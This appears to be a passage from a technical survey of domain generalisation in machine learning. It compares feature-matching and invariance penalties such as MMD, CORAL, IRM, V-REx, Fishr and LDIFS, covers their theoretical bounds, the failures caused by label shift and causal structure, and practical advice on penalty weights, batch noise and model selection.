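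Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what the pre-trained features need to provide in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*. Before any fine-tuning, they computed the cosine between each image's features and the text features of its correct label, using the same five datasets. They called an image well aligned if this cosine was at least 0.21. They removed images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as text.

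| Test images | Zero-shot | ERM | MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 79.0% | 71.1% | 81.7% |
| Poorly aligned | 48.1% | 47.0% | 52.4% |

MIRO beat ERM by 10.6 points on well-aligned images and by 5.4 on poorly aligned ones. On the well-aligned images, ERM did worse than the model without fine-tuning, so most of MIRO's lead there came from avoiding the accuracy loss that ERM caused. On the poorly aligned images from VLCS, however, ERM beat MIRO, 76.4% to 73.7%.

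The limit of preserving pre-trained features is clearest on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs. On its poorly aligned images, MIRO reached 18.5% accuracy, while a model also trained on images from the test environment reached 83.2%. The images contained enough information to identify the animals, but the model trained with MIRO failed to use much of it.

### When the pre-trained features are spurious

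Keeping a model close to its starting point also preserves its faults, as both Mukhoti and colleagues and Huang and colleagues warn. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced a fault by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog images and pre-training a network on the modified dataset. They then adapted the network to new tasks whose training images had no squares. Adding a square at test time still caused errors. The effect was strongest when they retrained only the last layer, but it persisted when they fine-tuned the whole network.

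We can see why in a linear model, where the gradient for each example is a multiple of its input. Training therefore never changes the weights in a direction that no training input contains. If the yellow square is absent from the new data, training on that data can't correct the network's response to it. LDIFS can't either, because it compares the two models only on that data.

Salman and colleagues then scattered squares at random across the classes of the new training data. Fine-tuning the whole network now removed the dependence on the square, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. They did not test LDIFS, but a strong LDIFS penalty holds the features nearly fixed, so it would probably make the dependence harder to remove.

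The same concern applies to unintended faults. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that, on a dataset of celebrity faces, changing the strength of a spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% cut the bias from pre-training almost in half, with no loss of performance. A feature penalty would also hinder this kind of correction.

CLIP is an imperfect anchor. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models, including spurious visual correlations and errors caused by text in images. But CLIP was less prone to spurious correlations than the linear classifiers in the comparison.

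Fine-tuning can also teach a model new spurious correlations even as its accuracy on shifted data improves. *StarFT* (2025) examined FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same kind of loss used in pre-training. On ImageNet, FLYP raised accuracy on both ordinary and shifted test sets, but the model still learned spurious correlations from the fine-tuning images. Higher average accuracy on shifted data is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on features like colour.

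## Choosing a penalty to suit the shift

A penalty that matches a statistic across environments can help only if that statistic already matches for the features worth keeping. Users therefore need to know something about how the environments differ before they choose a penalty.

Suppose a model has to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. If the hospitals treat similar patients but use different stains, signs of a tumour are equally common everywhere, and MMD or CORAL can remove the stain's effect from the features. If one hospital is a cancer centre, more of its slides contain tumours, so even the useful features have a different overall distribution there. Within each class, tumour or healthy, the features should still be similar across hospitals, which suggests class-conditional matching.

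Correlation shift also calls for a penalty that uses labels. Suppose pathologists put ink marks on most tumour slides at one hospital and on fewer at another. Ink predicts the label at both hospitals, but not equally well. Class-conditional matching, IRM, V-REx and Fishr can all detect this difference, so the choice between them depends on what else varies. For example, V-REx is a poor choice if one hospital's labels contain more mistakes, because it penalises a model that relies on tumour features for having a higher risk there.

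| Method | Statistic matched | Labels used? | Assumption about useful features | Shift it suits | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Feature distribution | No | Equally common in every environment | Diversity shift | Label shift; a spurious feature that is equally common everywhere |
| CORAL | Feature covariance, sometimes also the mean | No | Same covariance in every environment | Diversity shift | As for MMD; differences beyond the covariance |
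| Class-conditional matching | Feature distribution within each label | Yes | Each class looks the same everywhere | Correlation shift, label shift | A change in the make-up of a class |
| IRM | Best classifier on the features | Yes | Same relation to the label | Correlation shift | Too few environments; label shift |
| V-REx | Risk | Yes | Equally accurate everywhere | Correlation shift | Noisier labels in one environment |
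| Fish | Average gradient | Yes | Learning them in one environment helps in the others | Spurious features specific to one environment | A spurious feature that helps in every training environment |
| Fishr | Gradient variance | Yes | Similar spread of errors everywhere | Correlation shift | Noisier labels in one environment; label shift |
| LDIFS | Features of the pre-trained model | No | Already present before fine-tuning | Diversity shift that pre-training covered | Spurious features in the pre-trained model |

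### The bound behind feature matching

The usual theoretical argument for matching features comes from domain adaptation, from a labelled source environment $S$ to an unlabelled target environment $T$. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that every rule $h$ in a chosen family satisfies

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+d(S,T)+J,$$

where the risk is the error rate. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of the inputs in $S$ and some fraction in $T$, and $d(S,T)$ is the largest gap between these fractions for any pair of rules in the family. $J$ is the smallest total error, $R_S+R_T$, that a single rule can achieve.

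To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the smallest total error. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in the target at most $d(S,T)$ more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

Labelled source data give an estimate of $R_S$, and unlabelled data from both environments give an estimate of $d$. A method that fits the source labels and matches features reduces these first two terms. But $J$ also depends on the representation, and measuring it requires target labels. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) pointed out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that moving from the inputs to a representation cannot lower $J$, because every rule on the features is also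 a rule on the inputs.

In the two-feature example, environment A is the source and the test environment is the target. With both features, the best single rule is to follow shape, so $J=0.25+0.25=0.5$. With colour alone, every rule has a total error of 1.

| Feature kept | Source error | Distance $d$ | $J$ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
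| Shape | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The bound holds for both features, but minimising the terms that can be measured selects colour.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave an example in which matching the two environments' distributions causes errors. The source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A rule that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no mistakes in either environment. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs makes both distributions match perfectly on the interval from 0 to 1, but the labels are then opposite at every point. Any rule is therefore wrong in exactly one environment at each point, so the two error rates sum to 1.

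Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces $J$ with the average difference between the environments' label probabilities given the features. For colour, this difference is 0.8, so the bound is $0.10+0.80=0.90$. For shape, the difference is 0, so the bound is $0.25+0=0.25$. Both bounds equal the true target error, but calculating the difference still requires target labels.

Domain generalisation has a further difficulty, because there are no test inputs from which to estimate $d$. Matching A with B brings those two environments together without necessarily bringing either closer to the test environment. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, derived a bound for this setting:

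$$R_T\le\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^mR_e+\kappa+\alpha\,\varepsilon .$$

Here each error rate is an average over the classes, and $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. $\kappa$ is the largest distance between the features of any two training environments within a class, so class-conditional matching reduces it. $\varepsilon$ is the distance, within each class, between the inputs of the test environment and those of the nearest training environment. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ during training. The factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is small if the representation maps all inputs to similar features.

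For a network that computes its features without random noise, $\alpha$ is 1 unless all inputs have the same features. In the two-feature example, B is the training environment nearest to the test environment, and $\varepsilon=0.8-0.1=0.7$. The bound is $0.15+0.10+0.70=0.95$ for colour and $0.25+0+0.70=0.95$ for shape. The bounds are equal, so they give no reason to prefer shape, although the true test error is 0.90 for colour and 0.25 for shape.

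Shui and colleagues treat the features as slightly noisy and penalise representations that change rapidly with the input. They illustrate the danger with two environments, one with inputs between 0 and 2 and the other with inputs between 3 and 5. A representation can cut the second interval in two and rearrange the pieces to line up with the first, which matches the features within each class and gives no training errors. But the cut has to fall exactly on the boundary between the classes. If the inputs shift slightly at test, some end up on the wrong side of the cut.

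New environments can also contain useful features that never occurred in training. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that each label depends only on the *core factors* of an image. They prove that a model is optimal in a new environment if it depends only on these factors, minimises the training loss, and was trained on data that include every core factor found there. If the new environment contains a breed of dog that no training image shows, the guarantee does not apply, even if the model ignores every background.

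### Why label shift defeats matched features

Suppose tumours appear on 50% of the slides from one hospital and 90% of those from another, and a network matches its feature distributions perfectly. Any classifier on these features must predict "tumour" equally often at both hospitals. Call this fraction $q$. A classifier's error rate is at least the difference between how often it predicts a tumour and how often tumours occur, because each mistake changes the number of predicted tumours by one. So

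$$R_1+R_2\ge|q-0.5|+|q-0.9|\ge0.4 .$$

The two error rates sum to at least 0.4, however easy the tumours are to see. If the feature distributions are a total variation distance of $\tau$ apart, the predicted fractions can differ by at most $\tau$, so the minimum sum falls to $0.4-\tau$.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound in terms of the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the square root of the divergence that DANN minimises:

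$$R_S+R_T\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{labels})-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{features})\big)^2 .$$

Zhao and colleagues' bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. They acknowledge that it is not always tight. For the two hospitals, it gives a minimum of only about 7%, so the direct argument is stronger.

If the first hospital is the source and the model makes no mistakes there, at least 40% of its predictions at the second hospital are wrong. In adaptation, there are no labels from the second hospital to reveal these errors. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls algorithms that match features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

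In domain generalisation, both hospitals have labels, so the training risk counteracts the penalty. But a large $\lambda$ can still do harm. A feature that always equals the label, coded as ±1, has a mean of 0 at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second. If the penalty is the squared difference between the means, this feature's penalty is 0.64. Always predicting a tumour has no penalty and an average error of 0.30, so its objective is lower than the feature's once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.47.

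Johansson and colleagues tested the effect by training DANN on MNIST digits and removing more and more digit classes from the unlabelled target data. When the target was also MNIST, the remaining target images resembled images in the source, so ordinary training should have been enough, but DANN still became steadily less accurate as the label distributions moved apart. When the target was MNIST-M, which puts the digits over random photographs, DANN helped under a small label shift but eventually did no better than training on the source alone. The features still held the information needed to classify the digits, since retraining only the classifier on target labels gave almost the accuracy of a fully supervised model.

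The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is less direct. They trained DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose sharply in fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in appearance.

Class-conditional matching avoids the problem, and so does weighting the classes equally in every environment, as Ya Li and colleagues did for one of their discriminators. Shui and colleagues proved that, when the classes are balanced, matching within classes also matches the overall distributions. With either solution, we still don't know how common each class will be at test time, so the model may still diagnose flu too often in summer.

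Label shift also causes a problem for IRM. If shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, an input with shape +1 has label +1 with probability 75% when the labels are balanced, but 96% when 90% of them are positive. The best classifier on shape therefore differs between environments, which violates IRM's constraint. IRMv1 would not penalise a predictor with weight 1.10 on shape and no offset, because rescaling its output cannot lower the risk in either environment.

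### Which way the causes run

However, whether to match overall or within each label depends on how the data arose, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They consider a recorded attribute $Z$ that should not affect predictions, such as the genre of a film in a review. A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* if changing $Z$, and whatever it affects in the text, would leave the prediction unchanged. Ordinary data never include the same review with a different genre, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what counterfactual invariance implies for data that can be observed.

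Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from a review. The rating influences the text, because people praise films they liked. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, praise will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies. A penalty that matched features across genres overall would therefore discourage the model from using praise. But praise can be equally common in both genres among reviews with the same rating, so the penalty should match features across genres separately for each rating.

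When a model predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful, the text influences the label, because readers vote after reading it. Let $Z$ be the sentiment of the review, and suppose that people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. The type of product is then a common cause of sentiment and votes. Writing quality can have the same distribution in positive and negative reviews overall, so the penalty should match the two groups overall, but not within each label. Among reviews marked helpful, the negative ones more often concern products whose buyers rarely vote, so they had to be better written to get votes.

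Sometimes the text influences the label, but the correlation comes from how the data were collected. For example, a dataset might include only some combinations of sentiment and votes. The penalty should then match within each label, provided that the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect contains all the other information about the label.

Veitch and colleagues tested these rules by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with MMD penalties on Amazon reviews. They added a spurious signal by marking the words "the" and "a", then changed the marks at test. Matching within labels reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for matching overall. Strong overall matching also reduced ordinary accuracy. In a test with real sentiment words, where the label influenced the text, matching overall made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment. On sentence pairs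 from MultiNLI, matching within labels greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, while matching overall did no better than training without a penalty.

These penalties match across values of $Z$ within a single environment, whereas MMD and CORAL match across environments. In environment A of the two-feature example, the average shape is 0.4 among inputs with colour +1 and −0.4 among those with colour −1. A penalty that matches across colours without separating the labels would therefore penalise shape, even though shape has the same overall distribution in A and B. Among inputs with label +1, the average shape is 0.5 for both colours. Veitch and colleagues show that matching within labels across environments can also be correct when the label influences the features. However, they call the agreement "essentially a coincidence", because $Z$ and the environment have different causal roles.

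### No single constraint covers every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this analysis to data with several spurious attributes. They assume that the useful features cause the label, and list the independence constraints these features satisfy for each type of attribute.

| Relation between attribute and label | Example | Valid way to match across the attribute |
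|---|---|---|
| None | Stain on a tissue slide | Overall or within each label |
| The label influences the attribute | Colour in Colored MNIST | Within each label |
| A common cause influences both | Product type affects sentiment and votes | Overall |
| Selection of the data depends on both | Only some combinations enter the dataset | Within each label |

If a predictor violates a constraint that the useful features satisfy, there is an environment where its risk is higher than in others. No constraint appears in every row of the table, so a method that always uses the same constraint must fail on some dataset, even if the data have only one spurious attribute.

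Kaur and colleagues place MMD, CORAL and DANN under overall matching, and class-conditional MMD and C-DANN under matching within labels. They place IRM and V-REx under a third constraint, that the label is independent of the environment given the features. V-REx fits this classification only loosely, because in the earlier regression problem, predicting from the cause satisfied IRM's constraint but had risks of 10 and 20, and V-REx penalised that difference. The theorem does not directly cover Fish, Fishr or LDIFS, because their penalties do not correspond to a fixed independence constraint of this kind.

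The useful features can also differ between environments. For example, more women might visit one hospital than another, and sex might affect the disease. Matching features across hospitals is then wrong, whether overall or within each label. The constraints that remain valid compare values of the attribute within each environment, so the user needs a record of the attribute.

Kaur and colleagues tested this on small NORB, a dataset of photographs of toys. Lighting was correlated with the type of object, and each environment contained different toys. Their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), uses MMD to enforce whichever constraint is valid.

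| How the penalty matched features across lighting conditions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and environment | 85.4% |

The valid constraint did best by a clear margin. But even the worst constraint scored 7 points higher than ERM, which reached 65.5%, and some of CACM's advantage must come from knowing the lighting in each photograph. Kaur and colleagues also chose settings on data that followed the test distribution. With the wrong constraint, accuracy fell as $\lambda$ increased, eventually dropping below 40%.

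The data can sometimes show which row of the table applies. If the attribute is independent of the label, the first row does. If they are correlated and the environment does not help predict the label once the attribute is known, selection created the correlation. If the environment does help, the label influences the attribute when the inputs have the same distribution in every environment given both attribute and label. Otherwise, the attribute and label have a common cause. In the two-feature example, an input with colour +1 has label +1 with probability 90% in environment A and 80% in B, so the environment helps predict the label, which rules out selection. Given colour and label, the inputs have the same distribution in both environments, which correctly indicates that the label influences colour.

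This procedure works only if the user has recorded all the attributes, the attributes correlated with the label are all of one type, and the useful features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise, someone has to know how the data were generated.

### How many environments are enough

A suitable constraint can still fail if there are too few environments to test it. In the earlier example, the sum of two spurious features looked invariant because their means were (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other. In linear Gaussian models of this kind, IRM and V-REx need more environments than there are spurious features. Two later methods need far fewer because they also use differences in the features' variances.

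*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposed two methods that find the invariant features directly. One of them, ISR-Mean, computes the average input with label +1 in each environment, keeps the directions in which these averages do not vary, and trains a classifier on them. In the two-feature example, the averages are (0.5, 0.8) in A and (0.5, 0.6) in B, so it would keep shape and drop colour. With $d_s$ spurious features, ISR-Mean needs $d_s+1$ environments, as IRM does, but it avoids IRM's difficult optimisation.

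ISR-Cov uses covariances and needs only two environments. Within a class, the covariance of the inputs in environment $e$ is

$$\sigma_c^2\,PP^\top+\sigma_e^2\,QQ^\top,$$

where the matrices $P$ and $Q$ describe how the invariant and spurious features combine to form the input. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the first term and leaves a multiple of $QQ^\top$, which reveals every spurious direction at once. This depends on a strong assumption, that all the spurious features have the same variance $\sigma_e^2$ and that it changes between environments. If half of them kept the same variance, the subtraction would miss that half.

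Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow the spurious covariances to be much more varied. To keep $r$ features out of $d$, a linear projection has $rd$ entries to determine, and matching covariances gives roughly $r^2$ equations per environment. Matching all the environments at once would therefore take more than about $d/r$ of them. Iterative feature matching (IFM) works in rounds instead:

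1. Take a small group of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the projection that keeps as many features as possible while making their second moments agree, within each label, across the group.
3. Pass the projected features to the next round, and stop when only $r$ remain.

A combination of spurious features that happens to agree in one group is unlikely to agree in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the features, so the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of $d_s$. If each round halved the number of spurious features, removing 1,024 of them would take about ten rounds, whereas IRM would need more than 1,024 environments.

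The guarantee assumes a linear model with Gaussian features, unlimited data from each environment and a known number of invariant features. Most importantly, it assumes that the spurious covariances contain independent random variation in every environment. The two-feature example doesn't meet these assumptions. Colour and shape are always +1 or −1, so the second moment of each (the average of its square) is 1 within each label in both environments. Either feature alone therefore satisfies IFM's matching condition, so IFM cannot distinguish between them.

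Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues' result does not transfer directly to CORAL, although they present it as support for feature matching in general. A network can reduce the CORAL penalty by shrinking its features, whereas IFM's projections cannot shrink them. CORAL also matches all the environments at once while fitting the labels, whereas IFM divides them into rounds. A benchmark such as PACS, with three training environments, has too few to divide this way.

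In a more general analysis, Gouk and colleagues (2024) treat environments as random draws from a larger population. They prove a bound that includes a term for how well the model could fit random labels on a sample with just one example from each environment. With four hospitals, that sample contains four examples, no matter how many slides each hospital supplies.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* that this analysis ignores the geometry of the space of environments. They use a Wasserstein distance between environments and derive a bound that depends on the invariance and curvature of the representation space. Curvature matters because it affects how closely random quantities concentrate around their averages. They define invariance as $1/\sqrt{C-1}$. To get $C$, they take the ratio of the feature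 density in one environment to the average density over all environments, average its square, and use the largest value across environments. For a two-valued feature that is evenly split on average but 90–10 in the most extreme environment, $C=1.64$ and the invariance is 1.25.

Like MMD, this measure misses changes in the relation between a feature and the label. Colour is evenly split in every environment of the two-feature example, so $C$ is 1 and the invariance is infinite. Wang, Bai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the relation between inputs and labels does not change. They also require every environment to be close to the average, because they consider unrestricted domain generalisation infeasible.

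### Reweighting instead of invariance

Sometimes no useful feature has a fixed relation to the label. A cough, for example, is stronger evidence of flu in winter than in summer. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a separate classifier for each training environment and decide which to trust in a new environment.

The LADDER method trains two encoders. One extracts content features for predicting the label, and the other extracts style features that help identify the environment. LADDER then freezes both encoders and fits one classifier per environment on the content features. At test time, it computes the style features of a set of unlabelled inputs and measures the distance $d_e$ between their distribution and that of each training environment. It gives the $K$ nearest environments weights proportional to $\exp(-d_e/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the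 closest ones dominate, and predicts from the weighted average of their classifiers' scores. For example, if records from a new clinic often mention hay fever, LADDER could give more weight to classifiers from summer clinics.

LADDER therefore needs unlabelled data from the test environment, which domain generalisation normally rules out. Jiang and colleagues still call the method domain generalisation because these data change only the weights, not the encoders or classifiers.

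The central assumption is that environments with similar styles have similar prediction rules. Under this and other conditions, Jiang and colleagues bound the error in the combined classifier's weights. The bound is a sum of terms for the errors in the separate classifiers, the errors in the estimated styles, and the gap between the new environment and its $K$ nearest neighbours. For $E$ training environments whose styles vary in $k$ independent ways, the gap term is proportional to $(K/E)^{1/k}$. If $k=5$ and $K$ is fixed, halving the gap term requires 32 times as many training environments.

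They report better accuracy on FMoW and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs. Both datasets have many environments. LADDER would not solve the two-feature example, because the distribution of colours is the same everywhere and so doesn't indicate which classifier to trust. If the content encoder keeps both features, the classifiers give colour weights of 2.20 in A and 1.39 in B. Every average with positive weights lies between these values and exceeds shape's weight of 1.10, so the combined model still relies more on colour than on shape. V-REx allows negative weights, so it can extrapolate beyond the training environments, whereas LADDER can only interpolate between the rules it has learned.

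## Setting the penalty weight and selecting a model

After choosing a penalty to suit the shift, a user must still set its weight λ and decide which trained model to keep. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without a rule for making these choices, because any such rule needs its own assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments.

### Training step by step

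Procedures differ between papers, but a reasonable run goes like this:

1. Hold out about 20% of each training environment for validation, and fix the rule for choosing a model before seeing any results.
2. At every step, draw the same number of examples from each environment. PACS has 3,929 sketches but only 1,670 photographs, so random draws from the pooled data would make the photographs' statistics much noisier.
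3. Train with λ at zero or a small value until validation accuracy levels off.
4. Raise λ and keep training. Repeat the run for several values of λ, spaced by factors of about ten.
5. At regular intervals, record each environment's risk and the penalty before multiplying by λ, on both training and held-out data.
6. Choose a checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the weights, by the rule from step 1.

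A value of λ that works for one penalty is a poor guide to the value another needs. In the two-feature example with the error rate as the risk, the shape rule overtakes the colour rule at λ = 2.5 for class-conditional matching, 40 for V-REx and 82 for Fishr. Most users therefore search over a wide range, although Xie and colleagues derived a tuning scheme from theory for their variant of V-REx. The exact range may matter little. When Ramé and colleagues widened the range for Fishr's λ from 10–10,000 to 10–100,000, average accuracy on DomainBed changed by at most 0.1 points.

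### The jump at epoch 190

The best-known schedule comes from the IRM experiments on Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues tried 50 random settings and chose one that kept λ low for 190 epochs, then raised it to about 91,257 for the rest of the 501 epochs. The V-REx and Fishr experiments reused this schedule.

The two-feature example shows why IRMv1 needs the delay. Take a model that uses only shape, with logistic weight $a$. Its IRMv1 penalty is

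$$\big(a\,(\sigma(a)-0.75)\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is zero at the best weight, 1.10, but it is also zero at $a=0$, and it peaks at about 0.0041 in between. With λ at 91,257, that peak adds about 370 to the objective, whereas moving from $a=0$ to 1.10 lowers the risk by only 0.13. Gradient descent from small starting weights would stop at $a\approx2/\lambda\approx0.00002$, where every prediction is almost exactly 50%. A period of ordinary training takes the model past the peak first. At the ERM solution, a small step that lowers the penalty also lowers colour's weight.

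V-REx and Fishr have no such barrier in this example. A shape-only model has a V-REx penalty of zero at every weight, and its Fishr penalty falls as the model learns. That may be why the delay mattered little for Fishr on DomainBed's Colored MNIST, where it raised accuracy in the environment with reversed colours from 29.5% to 34.0%, a gain of about one standard error.

Waiting too long is also a mistake, because once a network has memorised its training data, the penalty has nothing left to reduce. The right time to apply the penalty depends on the size of the network, the learning rate and the amount of data, so there is no reason to expect epoch 190 to suit another problem. The search that produced this schedule also used the test environment. Good results with the schedule therefore show that the penalties can work on Colored MNIST, but not that a user could have found the schedule without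 the test data.

A sudden jump in λ can also make training unstable. For a colour-only model with weight $b$, the V-REx penalty is $0.0025b^2$, so the curvature of the weighted penalty is $0.005\lambda$, or about 456 at λ = 91,257. Plain gradient descent then diverges at any learning rate above about 0.0044. Without the penalty, the curvature is at most 0.25, so the limit is at least 8. Dividing the whole loss by λ after the jump or lowering the learning rate avoids the problem.

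### What small batches do to the penalty

Most of the penalties square a difference between two estimates. If $\hat x_A$ and $\hat x_B$ are unbiased estimates of some statistic from independent batches, then

$$\mathbb E(\hat x_A-\hat x_B)^2=(x_A-x_B)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat x_A)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat x_B).$$

The last two terms do not average out over many batches, because they are part of the expected batch loss, which stochastic gradient descent minimises.

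For V-REx, this noise can reverse the comparison between shape and colour. The shape rule has the same error rate in both environments, but it makes more errors than the colour rule, so its batch averages vary more. The table gives the average V-REx penalty, using the error rate as the risk.

| Examples per environment | Colour rule | Shape rule | λ above which shape wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0103 | 0.0117 | None |
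| 32 | 0.0045 | 0.0029 | 66 |
| 512 | 0.0026 | 0.0002 | 41 |
| All the data | 0.0025 | 0 | 40 |

When batches contain 12 or fewer examples from each environment, the penalty is higher for relying on shape than for relying on colour. DomainBed's random search draws batch sizes between 8 and 512 for the MNIST datasets, and about one run in nine uses 12 or fewer. Arjovsky and colleagues used batches of 25,000, which avoided the problem.

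One remedy, as in IRMv1, is to multiply two independent estimates instead of squaring one. Here, each half of the batch would give one estimate of the differences between environments. A moving average like Fishr's also reduces the noise.

Covariance matrices are harder to estimate because they have so many entries. In the two-feature example, batches of 32 add about 0.007 to the CORAL loss, more than five times its true value of 0.00125. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so about 2.1 million distinct covariances must be estimated from perhaps 32 images. If the features were independent and Gaussian with variance 1 in both environments, the true CORAL loss would be zero, but its average over batches of $n$ would be about $1/(2(n-1))$, or 0.016 for $n=32$. Shrinking the features reduces this error, so minimising the loss pushes the network further towards small features. The unbiased MMD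 estimate avoids this systematic error but is still noisy.

Class-conditional penalties split the same batch by class, so each estimate uses fewer images. OfficeHome has 65 classes, so a batch of 32 images from one environment contains no examples of most of them.

V-REx is also noisy because it computes the variance from only a few environments, and larger batches cannot reduce this noise. If the risks of three environments were random draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of their sample variance would be as large as the true variance.

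### Signs of failure

A low penalty is not enough to show that training went well. The table lists patterns to look for in the records from step 5.

| Problem | Penalty on training data | Training risk | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed representation | Near zero | Near guessing in every environment | Features barely differ between inputs |
| λ too large | Low | Rises in every environment when λ rises | A smaller λ restores accuracy |
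| Memorised training data | Near zero | Near zero | Risk and penalty are much higher on held-out data |
| Unstable training | Jumps | Jumps | Results differ widely between random seeds |

Measures of invariance that are separate from the penalty also fail to detect collapse. *CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) proposed a score that compares the average prediction in one training environment with the average in another, after reweighting the second environment's inputs to match the first's. The score is divided by the same quantity for ERM, so ERM scores 1 and perfect invariance scores 0. A representation that is zero for every input also scores 0, so the paper advises weighing the score against accuracy. In the two-feature example, labels and features are balanced, so the average prediction is the same in every environment whatever features the model uses. The score is then zero divided by zero,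 which is undefined.

A network that has memorised its training data can have a very small V-REx penalty, which is easy to mistake for success. If the risks in two environments are 0.001 and 0.002 on the training data but 0.3 and 0.5 on held-out data, the penalty is 0.00000025 on the training data and 0.01 on the held-out data. Even at λ = 1,000, the training penalty adds only 0.00025 to the loss. Raising λ after this point is unlikely to help, so it is better to restart training with an earlier increase in λ, stronger weight decay or a smaller network.

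An average can hide an unstable run. In Ramé and colleagues' table of DomainBed results, MMD averages 23.5% accuracy on DomainNet over three repetitions, with a standard error of 9.4, while ERM averages 41.3% with a standard error of 0.1. Two results near 33% and one near 5% would produce MMD's figures, so at least one repetition probably failed almost completely. Shi and colleagues report 39.4% for MMD on the same dataset, with a standard error of 0.8, probably from an earlier release of DomainBed's results. IRM and V-REx also varied a lot on DomainNet, with standard errors of 5.1 and 3.7. Anyone using these penalties should repeat the chosen setting with several seeds and look at each result separately.

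### Two rules for choosing a model

*Training-domain selection* pools the held-out data from all the training environments and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this assumes the training and test data follow similar distributions. *Test-domain selection*, which they call an oracle, uses held-out data from the test environment. To limit the advantage this gives, DomainBed allows each of 20 random hyperparameter settings to be evaluated on the test environment only once, at the end of training.

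The two rules give very different results on Colored MNIST. With training-domain selection, all ten methods in Shi and colleagues' table score between 51.5% and 52.0%. With test-domain selection, the methods in Ramé and colleagues' table range from 57.0% to 68.8%. These scores are averages over three tests, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time.

| Selection | Method | Test: colour 90% | Test: colour 80% | Test: colour 10% | Average |
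|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 71.7% | 72.9% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Training-domain | V-REx | 72.4% | 72.9% | 10.2% | 51.8% |
| Training-domain | Fishr | 72.3% | 73.5% | 10.1% | 52.0% |
| Test-domain | ERM | 71.8% | 72.9% | 28.7% | 57.8% |
| Test-domain | V-REx | 72.8% | 73.0% | 55.2% | 67.0% |
| Test-domain | Fishr | 74.1% | 73.3% | 58.9% | 68.8% |

The first two tests are easy. When the 90% environment is held out, for example, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, an average of 45%, so even ERM learns shape. Only the last test, which holds out the 10% environment, requires a model to ignore a feature that predicts the label in training. The validation data for that test come from the training environments and contain the same spurious correlation. The colour rule is 85% accurate on them and the shape rule 75%, so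 training-domain selection rejects any run in which the penalty succeeded. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation for the low scores of many methods on DomainBed.

Selection also accounts for part of the improvement in the last test. ERM has no penalty, yet its accuracy rises from 10.0% to 28.7% when selection among the 20 settings uses data from the test environment.

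Researchers disagree about which selection rule to use. Ramé and colleagues defend test-domain selection because the right amount of invariance depends on the test environment. λ should be small if colour still predicts the label there and large if the correlation reverses. Like Chen and colleagues, they also consider test-domain selection more realistic, since few people would deploy a model without checking it on some data from the new environment.

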